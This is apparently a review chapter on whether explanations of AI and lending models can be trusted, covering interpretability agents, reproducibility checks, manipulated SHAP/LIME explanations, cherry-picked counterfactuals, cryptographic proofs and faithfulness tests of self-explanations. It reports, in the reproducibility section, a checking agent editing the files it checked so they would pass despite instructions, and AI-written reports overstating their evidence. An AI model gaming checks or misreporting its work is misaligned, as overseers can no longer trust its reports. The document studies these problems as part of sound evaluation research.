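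Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups for each question and adjusted the strength of the intervention, so these figures describe the best case. Across all pairs of states, the method succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features given the same adjustments. On questions about who painted a picture, the method succeeded only 18.9% of the time. A developer who wants to trust a label would learn more from this kind of test than from a correlation, but success on one subject may not carry over to another.

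### Comparing an agent with experts

In all of these pipelines, people decide which experiments to run. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, March 2026) describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that chooses its own experiments. It studies one part of a circuit at a time. Most of these parts are *attention heads*, units within attention layers that gather information from particular words. The agent can check which words a head attends to, see which next words its output makes more likely, and replace that output with the head's output on another prompt. After each round, it writes several hypotheses and proposes new experiments. The agent used about 14 tool calls per part, and Claude then grouped the parts by function.

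Haklay and colleagues tested the agent against six published circuit analyses. Two covered naming the person who receives something, in different models. The others covered predicting a later year, completing an acronym, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits had between 8 and 64 parts, which the original researchers had sorted into two to seven groups. As judge, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to a published one. The comparison was a one-pass system, in which Claude received the results of a fixed set of experiments and wrote a description straight away.

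Both systems often agreed with the experts, but not consistently. The agent scored about as well as the one-pass system, so being able to experiment brought no clear gain.

The scores may have missed some of the agent's advantages, because the judge saw only its conclusions. In the task about who receives something, the agent tested one head on sentences about companies and concluded that the head worked only for human names. The published description doesn't cover this, so the agent got no credit for finding it. But the agent also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments could have shown. An overseer who read the whole description couldn't easily tell which sentences came from an experiment.

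Matching can also be too easy. The published circuit for predicting a later year has two groups, one containing only attention heads and the other only MLP layers. A system could assign every part to the right group just by knowing its type.

A more serious problem is that an agent can agree with the experts by remembering or guessing. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which works out who receives something, without running experiments or searching the web. Claude correctly listed the three heads that copy the right name and the four that steer attention away from the wrong one. Yet it hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the published ones, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect recall. When asked about the circuit for tracking boxes, Claude said it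 didn't know of one but still outlined a mechanism much like the published one.

To find out how much the evidence mattered, they mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of themselves:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the results are untouched, and at $\alpha = 1$ they are entirely scrambled. Both systems did much worse once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so they were using the evidence. If Claude had been working from memory alone, the scrambling should have made little difference. Below 0.7, both systems' accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have been filling the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible, since a head that consistently attends to the right name would stand out across several prompts even in noisy data. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covered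 only one task.

### Doubts about human labels

Some disagreements between the agent and the experts came from the experts' mistakes. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this label. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages, it attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases.

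They found a similar problem in the circuit for tracking boxes. Its researchers had labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it into the answer. Only 12 of those heads attended most to the correct object on more than half of 500 prompts. One head did so on 90% of the prompts and another on 2%, so the label covers heads that behave very differently. This doesn't prove that the other 28 labels are wrong, because a head can contribute to an answer without attending most to the correct object.

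Human labels therefore need the same tests as generated ones. Agreement with human labels is also a poor measure of a system's accuracy, because a system that copied the experts' mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to measure how similar two attention heads are without needing known correct answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly affect the model. The researchers swap the part of each head that determines which words to attend to, and separately the part that determines what to copy from those words. After each swap, they measure how much the model's next-word predictions change over 40 prompts. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes.

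They then score each head by comparing its average distance $a$ to the rest of its group with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$ scores 0.5. A negative score means the head is more like the members of another group than those of its own. Across the five circuits tested, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.21 for the experts' groups, from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groups, and from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's groups. In four of the five circuits, the automatic groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the experts.

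This suggests that the measure captures something real, although even the experts' groups had only loosely similar members. The measure also does not depend on the labels, so swapping "copies the right name" and "suppresses the wrong name" between two groups would not change the score.

### Rerunning the research

A study's written conclusion can also conflict with its own numbers. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads an interpretability study, runs its code and compares the results with the report. They tried it on 30 research projects, ten by people and 20 by AI agents. Half of the AI agents' projects were attempts to reproduce published findings.

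One AI-written report concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit for identifying who receives something. A good circuit should keep most of the full model's preference for the right name, but this one kept −4.2% of it, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the research agent had memorised the published conclusion. Another AI-written report claimed to have found an important circuit for handling unanswerable questions, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts of the model.

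Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures overstate how serious the problems were, because one failure in any of three runs was enough, and some failures were as minor as a missing software package. Human-written projects had problems too. The published code for one paper on removing knowledge from language models left out the programs for two of the paper's experiments.

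The checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified, and 51 they had missed. It agreed with the reviewers more than 80% of the time. When it could read only the final report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45%. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one checked each project, so these figures need confirmation. But they suggest that a regulator should ask for working code along with any written account of a circuit.

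In early runs, the checking agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted its access to the files and tracked every change.

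## Manipulated explanations and what a proof can certify

SHAP does not edit files to pass checks, but the model's owner may have a lot to lose from an accurate explanation. The owner chooses SHAP's settings, as in the earlier example of the two baselines, and decides which results to release.

The owner can also shape the model itself. Researchers have built models that discriminate while LIME and SHAP give harmless-looking reasons for their decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments on predicting income and reoffending in which such models lost very little accuracy. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats one such attack with models that decide using only a protected feature, such as race or sex, while the explanations rank irrelevant features first. Here the input is ordinary,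 unlike the altered inputs in the studies of fragile saliency maps, and the calculation is correct, so an auditor who repeats it gets the same misleading answer.

The same paper proposes a measure that always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the attack, so the result doesn't show how well the measure would work against a new one. A language model's written reasoning shares this weakness with computed explanations, since training can also influence what the model writes.

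### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the ordinary choices in using an explanation method give a lender so much freedom that it hardly needs to attack the method. They distinguish cooperative contexts, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where the two sides' interests conflict. Their main example of an adversarial context is a refused loan. The lender expects the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to send one that nobody can contest.

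The argument starts from the applicant's needs. An explanation helps an applicant contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true. But a complex model's decision has no single true reason against which an examiner could check the explanation. Many explanations are therefore defensible, so the lender picks the one it likes best, and the examiner can't show that the choice was wrong.

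The lender's freedom comes from choosing the explanation method, its settings, the exact model, and the reference data with which the method compares the applicant. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual for a common type of model trained on German credit data. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined) made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. In a made-up example with two population groups, comparing a person with their own group instead of with everybody moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

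The argument assumes that lenders and applicants have opposed interests, which is only partly true. A lender loses money when it turns away people who would have repaid, so it has some reason to tell applicants how to qualify. Their interests clash most when the real reason for a denial is unlawful or embarrassing, which is also when an accurate explanation matters most. The argument also applies when the lender is honest, because an honest analyst with 100 counterfactuals must still choose one, and may well choose the one that causes the least trouble.

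### Who picks the method

Bordt and colleagues think the conflict can't be resolved, but a regulator could take away much of the lender's freedom by fixing the method, settings and reference data in advance. They would reply that there is no principled reason to prefer one method to another. That seems true, but a rule can be useful even if other rules would be equally justified. Accounting standards set how companies value their stock, partly so that they can't choose a formula after seeing the figures. The lender would still control the model, though, and an examiner would find it hard to argue that one accurate model was less legitimate than another.

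*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without such a rule. In its example, a lender tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change fewer features, so by its own rule it should have sent the second explanation. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation *cherry-picked* if it isn't ranked top under the rule the provider was really using.

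An auditor sees only the rule that the provider states, which the provider can choose afterwards. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the available explanations are:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rescaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
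| Second explanation | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The lender would choose the first explanation if it picked the one with the fewest changed features. It could instead pick the one with the shortest distance. To calculate distance, the lender puts income and age on a scale from 0 to 1, counts a change of gender or job type as 1, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The distance is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2}$ for the first explanation and $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2}$ for the second. The second is shorter, so the lender would choose the second explanation, and the letter would not mention gender. Distance is a standard way to rank counterfactuals, so an auditor would have little reason to object.

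Hinns and colleagues considered auditors who see the full procedure, part of it, or only the explanations. In practice, even auditors with full access had very limited ability to detect cherry-picking. Reasonable changes to the procedure often altered the usual quality scores by more than cherry-picking did, so the cherry-picked explanations didn't stand out. They conclude that reproducing an explanation doesn't certify that the provider followed its stated procedure, and recommend standardising the procedure over trying to detect manipulation later.

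### Who can query the model

Suppose an auditor can submit any application to Alice's lender and see the decision. Resubmitting Alice's application with only the gender changed would show that the decision depends on gender. Bordt and colleagues make the more general point that even the most basic check of an explanation, whether it has anything to do with the model, requires permission to query the model. An auditor with that permission should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for different groups on data the auditor has chosen.

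This is good advice for detecting discrimination. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* supports it by citing a proof that a provider can disguise an unfair model, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

But Bordt and colleagues call explanations at this stage "redundant", which seems too strong. A model may have hundreds of inputs, and an explanation can suggest which to test first. Bordt and colleagues also leave open how much an examiner can establish by querying alone. Full access to the code and training data would allow more powerful tests, but an examiner may not have time to run them.

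In the more limited form of querying that Bordt and colleagues describe, the lender calculates the answers privately and sends them to the examiner. A dishonest lender could calculate them with a compliant model and use another on its customers, so the examiner needs some assurance that the lender uses the same model for both.

### A proof that the lender ran LIME

Cryptography can provide much of that assurance. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two tools. The first is a *commitment*, a short string the lender publishes before receiving any applications. Like the checksum in the earlier example, it ties the lender to one model, but it is also designed to reveal nothing about the model's weights. The second is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets someone check that a calculation on secret numbers is correct without seeing the numbers. A false claim has only a negligible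 chance of passing this check.

The lender commits to its model's weights, and either publishes its LIME settings or commits to them too. For each application, it returns a prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. The applicant's software checks the proof.

LIME draws random samples, so a lender could keep trying new seeds until it got an explanation it liked. In *ExpProof*, the lender commits to one random number in advance and the applicant supplies another. The samples depend on the sum of the two, so the lender can't choose them.

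Fitting LIME's linear formula is also awkward, because proving every step of the search for the best fit would be slow. The proof instead shows that the lender's formula is close to the best one. If $l(w)$ is the error of the lender's formula $w$, and $w^*$ is the best possible formula, mathematicians can construct a second quantity $g(u,v)$ that never exceeds $l(w^*)$. It follows that

$$l(w) - l(w^*) \le l(w) - g(u,v)$$

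The software can calculate the right-hand side without knowing $w^*$. If it is tiny, the lender's formula must be nearly optimal.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 16 units each and 14 to 23 input features, and on random forests of five or six trees. For the networks with standard LIME, making a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a large server, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The proof was about 13 kilobytes. Rounding the weights for the cryptographic software lowered accuracy by about 1%. They also tested a version that first looks for a nearby input with the opposite decision, since LIME has little to explain if every sample gets the same answer. Proofs for that version took nearly five minutes to make.

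This is the strictest form of provenance. The applicant doesn't have to trust the lender to know which model, procedure and settings produced the explanation. The lender can't use a different model for difficult applicants or change the settings after seeing who has applied.

The explanation may still mislead. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a lender from training a model to give innocuous explanations for biased predictions. LIME would run correctly on that model, and the proof would be valid. They suggest that a cryptographic proof of how the lender trained the model could help, but they don't attempt one.

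The lender could also try many settings before committing and keep the most flattering one. The proof covers only the model's prediction. In the earlier example, the lender's software refused anyone with a missed payment, whatever the model's score, so a valid proof of the LIME explanation would give an applicant refused this way no hint of the real reason.

### A proof that some features suffice

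Logic-based explanations certify something about the model's behaviour. They are the minimal sets of features that guarantee an output, which Marques-Silva and Huang used to test relevance. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) calls such a set an *abductive explanation*. If the applicant's values are $v$, any other permitted input is $v'$, the output is $c$ and the set is $X$, the model $M$ must satisfy

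$$M(v') = c \quad \text{for every } v' \text{ with } v'_j = v_j \text{ for all } j \in X$$

The proof gives a much stronger guarantee than a LIME score, which comes from a sample of nearby inputs. Changing the features outside $X$ can't produce a counterexample, because the proof covers every combination of values they can take.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a short job history and also has either a low income or an address in certain postcodes. Write 1 when a condition is true, and let $x_1$ stand for the short job history, $x_2$ for the low income and $x_3$ for the postcode. The refusal rule is

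$$f = x_1 \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3)$$

The lender refuses an applicant with all three conditions, (1, 1, 1). Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 1 guarantees the refusal whatever the postcode, and fixing $x_1$ and $x_3$ at 1 guarantees it whatever the income. Each guarantee needs both conditions. If only $x_1$ were fixed, the other two could both be 0, and the lender would approve the loan. If $x_1$ were not fixed, the applicant could have a long job history, which would be enough for approval. So {$x_1$, $x_2$} and {$x_1$, $x_3$} are both correct, minimal explanations of the same refusal.

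The usual algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop them one by one, keeping a feature only if the guarantee fails without it. If it tries $x_2$ before $x_3$, it drops income and returns job history and postcode. If it tries $x_3$ first, it returns job history and income. The order is therefore another setting, and a lender that would rather not mention postcodes can choose the second order and still attach a valid proof.

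The applicant may then find a better-paid job and apply again with (1, 0, 1). The lender refuses again, this time because of the postcode. The first letter was true, but it guaranteed only that job history and income were enough for a refusal, not that changing one of them would be enough for a loan. An auditor could ask for every minimal explanation, or ask whether any of them includes the postcode, but a model with many features may have a great many such explanations.

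The other difficulty is computation time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that each check that a set suffices is an NP-complete problem for neural networks, so no known method solves every case efficiently as the network grows. The paper's algorithm starts with a much smaller, simplified network, built so that any set that suffices there also suffices for the original. Such a set may include features that the original doesn't need, so the algorithm gradually adds detail to the simplified network and shrinks the set.

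Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) say in *FAME* that their method is the first to scale to large networks while reducing the size of these explanations. It discards irrelevant features without going through them in a chosen order. The resulting explanations may be larger than a true minimal one, so the researchers also estimate the worst-case difference in size. Removing the order takes one choice away from the lender, but both explanations of the refusal above would still be correct.

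### Circuits that hold over a region

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove instead that a circuit stays close to the full network for every input in a region. If $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ the circuit with everything else fixed at a constant value such as zero, and $Z$ the region, the requirement is

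$$\| f_C(z) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

To check this, they put a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and give the combined network to a *verifier*, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. A search then deletes parts of the circuit one at a time and keeps each deletion only if the verifier confirms that the requirement still holds.

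They compared this with an ordinary search, which checks only the sampled inputs. The table shows how often circuits from the ordinary search met the requirement across the whole region, and the average time to find a circuit with the guarantee.

| Task | Parts in the network | Parts in ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that met the requirement | Parts in proven circuit | Time for proven circuit |
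|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

Hadad and colleagues also proved that some circuits stay accurate when the deleted parts take any values they could reach over a region of inputs, instead of one constant. This removes the need to choose a constant, a choice that affects many circuit searches. The method took up to 90 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary searches took less than a second.

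The ordinary circuits did badly partly because the requirement was strict about scores. On the digits, a circuit failed if its score for the correct digit could differ from the network's by more than 2. When the correct digit's score instead had to exceed the next highest by at least half the original margin, 73% of the ordinary circuits passed. Many of the failures in the table would therefore not have changed the answer.

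The regions are also small, and each circuit in the table covers slight changes to only three images. When Hadad and colleagues made the region five times wider for the digits, none of the ordinary circuits passed, and the proven circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 parts. A circuit that includes nearly the whole network explains little, so there seems to be a trade-off between how wide the guarantee is and how much the circuit can omit.

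A proven circuit needn't be the only one either. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with six parts and two binary inputs. The network combines its parts with XOR and always outputs the second input, $x_2$. One part computes $x_2$ directly and is a complete circuit. Two other parts, which output $x_1$ and $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, also give $x_2$ when combined, so they form a second circuit, though neither is enough alone. A search that removes unnecessary parts can end at either circuit, with a valid proof in both cases.

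### Certificates for language models

Networks with 72 parts are far smaller than any language model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) work with larger models by trying to prove something narrower, that an attention head keeps attending most to the same word when every number in the input embeddings changes slightly. Their largest model was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, where one sample took about 45 minutes. They certified 41.1% of the cases they tried in its second layer. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so the method probably failed to certify many heads that were stable.

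Zhang and colleagues found that a head can behave as expected on many single inputs even when they can certify that behaviour on very few. Earlier researchers had labelled two heads in GPT-2 Small as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word. On 60 test sentences, one head did so every time and the other did so 36 times. When Zhang and colleagues allowed a very small change to the embeddings, they could certify the first head on all 60 sentences but the second on only one.

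However, the changes they allow are tiny. The radii they mostly use are about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest change of word, so the region around a sentence contains no other real sentence. A lender could certify a head for one application and have no guarantee for the same application with "flat" replaced by "apartment". Beyond the first layer, the main results also rely on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues found no counterexamples in 450 checks, but this approach gives a weaker guarantee than a proof from the weights alone.

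Certified stability can even be misleading about which part of a model is useful. In a toy model with 1,218 parameters, the head with more stable attention was less useful because the task required attention to move with the input. Removing the more stable head left the model more resistant to adversarial inputs than removing the other head did.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation to prove how well a model performs on all its inputs. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.9% of the time on average.

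One can prove this by running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, but the number of inputs multiplies by 64 with each extra number in the list. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. Each model attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. This let them group inputs and check only the worst case in each group. Where the explanation left something out, they had to assume that the missing part did as much damage as possible.

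| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the detailed account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest proof in the table takes about 70 million times less compute than running every input, but it guarantees much lower performance than the model achieves. Part of the gap comes from noise. A matrix in the model might be a simple pattern plus small leftovers. In practice the leftovers mostly cancel out, but the proof has to allow for the worst combination. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, these allowances multiplied until the guarantee was worthless.

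Among proofs of the same length, those based on explanations that matched the model more closely gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a model's mechanism, whatever method produced them. Provenance then matters much less, because a short proof of 95% accuracy would give the same guarantee whether the explanation behind it came from a language model, a human or an automated search.

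So far this works only for small models on tasks with exact rules. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to an MLP layer that adds numbers on a clock face. It aims for a check whose compute grows with the sum of the number of parameters and the number of inputs, rather than their product. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to larger models is that people have written these proofs by hand. Automating this would help, but the proofs would still have to deal with the noise.

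A performance proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer. That is available for a task like finding the largest of four numbers, but usually not for deciding whether to approve a loan application. A lender could still define a narrower property, such as that changing only the applicant's postcode never changes the decision. For a small enough model, a verifier could check that property directly, without an explanation of how the model works.

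## Generated explanations tested against behaviour

An auditor can check a statement about a model, whatever the statement's provenance, by changing an input and watching the output. If the lender's language model writes that it refused an application because the applicant had not been in the job long enough, the auditor can lengthen the job history and resubmit. The last premise in the case for computed explanations was that generated text has no real connection to the model it describes. Sarkar argued for this premise from the way language models produce text, but researchers can also test it experimentally.

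### Self-explanations and attributions on the same tests

In the 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT's own word scores did about as well as LIME and occlusion. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, but its details still show how little a tie can mean. One test removed the words that an explanation ranked highest and recorded how far ChatGPT's confidence in its verdict fell. When ChatGPT wrote its scores before the verdict, removing its own top words lowered its confidence by 0.19, compared with 0.17 for LIME's and 0.15 for occlusion's. These differences are small for a sample of 100 sentences, and no method did best on every test.

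The tests may have been unable to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Another test checked whether an explanation ranked words by how much deleting them changed the model's output. Occlusion ranks words by that same effect, so it should have done very well, but every method scored close to zero. ChatGPT stated its confidence as a number in its reply, and deleting one word seldom changed that number, so the software's method of breaking ties determined most of the ranking.

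Asking ChatGPT for an explanation also changed how it classified the reviews. It was correct on 92% of them when it gave only a verdict, 88% when it gave a verdict and then explained it, and 85% when it explained first.

A later comparison seems to favour computed explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two versions of Tulu-2, an older open model, to judge the sentiment of short messages and name the one word that mattered most. They also chose a word with an erasure method, which hides each word in turn and picks the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's original answer. They then hid each chosen word separately and checked whether the answer changed. In the smaller version, hiding the model's word changed the answer in 12.4% of cases, and hiding the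 computed word changed it in 34.2%. In the larger version, the figures were 13.4% and 30.4%.

The erasure method had a big advantage because it chose its word by running much the same test in advance. With two possible verdicts, the word that most reduces the probability of one verdict is also the word most likely to flip it, so 34.2% is about the best score any one-word explanation could get. In the other two-thirds of cases, even an accurate one-word explanation would have failed the test. The models still seem to have been bad at naming the right word, since both scored less than half of that 34.2%.

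Herrewijnen and colleagues think that tests like these don't suit self-explanations at all. A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a changed answer might be chance. A missing comma may also change its answer, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model. When a tester deletes words, the model may fill the gap from its general knowledge. Models sometimes still predict a sentiment after the tester has deleted every emotional word, and some refuse to answer. If a language model writes the altered inputs, they may contain patterns that let the model under test pass without revealing how it reasons.

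These are good reasons to distrust scores obtained by deleting words, especially from single runs, but they aren't reasons to prefer computed explanations. LIME and SHAP also rely on altered inputs, so if a gap in the text makes the model behave strangely, their attributions will reflect that. Given these objections, a better test would need realistic inputs and repeated runs.

### Predicting answers to altered inputs

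*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, uses realistic inputs and starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then take another real patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features. A second model, the predictor, sees both patients and the first model's answer for the original patient. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

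If the predictors' accuracy is $A_0$ without explanations and $A_1$ with them, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. Their accuracy has risen by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictors.

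The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering three medical conditions, income, employee turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% when normalised. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family explained themselves better than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no such trend.

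So self-explanations do carry information about behaviour, which would be surprising if the strong form of Sarkar's claim were true. But these are averages, and the results varied widely. The mean gain was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations gave no benefit or did harm.

Some individual explanations were badly wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, which the stated principle doesn't explain. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it.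 This was true of about 6–9% of cases for the commercial models and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model.

In most of the datasets, there was little sign that the models were hiding prejudice in these cases. On the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, and no more common when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers conclude that the models mainly had trouble putting their reasoning about relevant features into words. The models had no obvious incentive to mislead, so the study can't show how they would behave if they had one.

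Randomness explains only part of the shortfall. The researchers ran two of the models many times to find their most likely answer to each question, then calculated the gain for a hypothetical predictor that always knew this answer. For Qwen3-32B, that gain was 77.8%, compared with a measured gain of 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. This addresses the objection about repeated runs fairly well, although sensitivity to small changes in wording could still account for some of the remaining errors.

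### Whether a model knows more about itself

An explanation could help a predictor even if it wasn't based on knowledge of the model's own reasoning. A sensible paragraph about heart disease might be useful whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
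|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' explanations of themselves were better than another model's explanations of them in all five families, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. In most families, some of the advantage might come from a model having access to its own earlier reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had an advantage.

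However, roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of the benefit came from information that the other model could infer from the question and the answer. The last tenth doesn't have to come from introspection either. Suppose a model generally gives more weight to chest pain than to cholesterol. This tendency will influence both its diagnoses and what it writes about heart disease. Its explanations will then predict its diagnoses better than another model's will, even if it can't observe its own calculations.

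An overseer who wants to predict a model's decisions hardly needs to know which of these is right, because the test doesn't depend on provenance. An auditor could give predictors a page of SHAP values, a circuit description or the lender's letter, and see which most helped them predict the decision on the next application. But the score would be an average, so it wouldn't help an applicant who received one of the highly misleading letters.

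### Naming the information that changed an answer

Sometimes an overseer only wants to know whether a particular piece of information influenced an answer. In October 2026, Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested this in *Did the Model Use That?* with quiz questions that came with a suggested answer. When a model gives the suggested answer, the user can't tell from the answer alone whether the model needed the suggestion or would have given that answer anyway.

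Zhou and colleagues asked each question with the suggestion and then four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as not influential if the model rejected it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of those four runs. They left out the cases in between.

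A model can then make two kinds of error. An *omission* is a failure to credit a suggestion that was influential, and a *false attribution* gives credit to a suggestion that wasn't. *Balanced accuracy* combines the two:

$$\text{BA} = 1 - \frac{\text{omission rate} + \text{false-attribution rate}}{2}$$

A model that never credits anything has an omission rate of 100% and a false-attribution rate of 0%, so it scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

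Eleven leading models scored only 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of them credited influential suggestions in 1–31% of cases. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions, but also 23% of the others. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions and 65% of the others, so its statements were very weak evidence of whether a suggestion had mattered.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models to do better, using a method called CREDIT. Each model answered questions and ended with a line naming the information it had relied on. A program corrected that line to match the repeated runs and left the reasoning and answer unchanged. The model then trained on the corrected responses, which required no human labelling.

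| Model | Omissions, before and after | False attributions, before and after | Balanced accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

The improvement came from the corrected content, not from practice at writing the line. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the correct lines among the examples, Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50. The untrained model reached 0.51 when told to name only information that changed its answer.

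These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it would score 0.76–0.89 without any training, because models rarely reach a wrong suggested answer on their own. A fairer test uses only the cases where the model's answer matched the suggestion, since the rule does no better than guessing on them. In these cases, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.68 to 0.82, though many errors remained.

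What a model learned also depended on the kinds of information in its training. After training on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI, Qwen3-8B also improved on two kinds it hadn't seen: labels attached to the question (0.51 to 0.75) and claims of expertise (0.68 to 0.79). When it was trained on user suggestions alone, its score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing.

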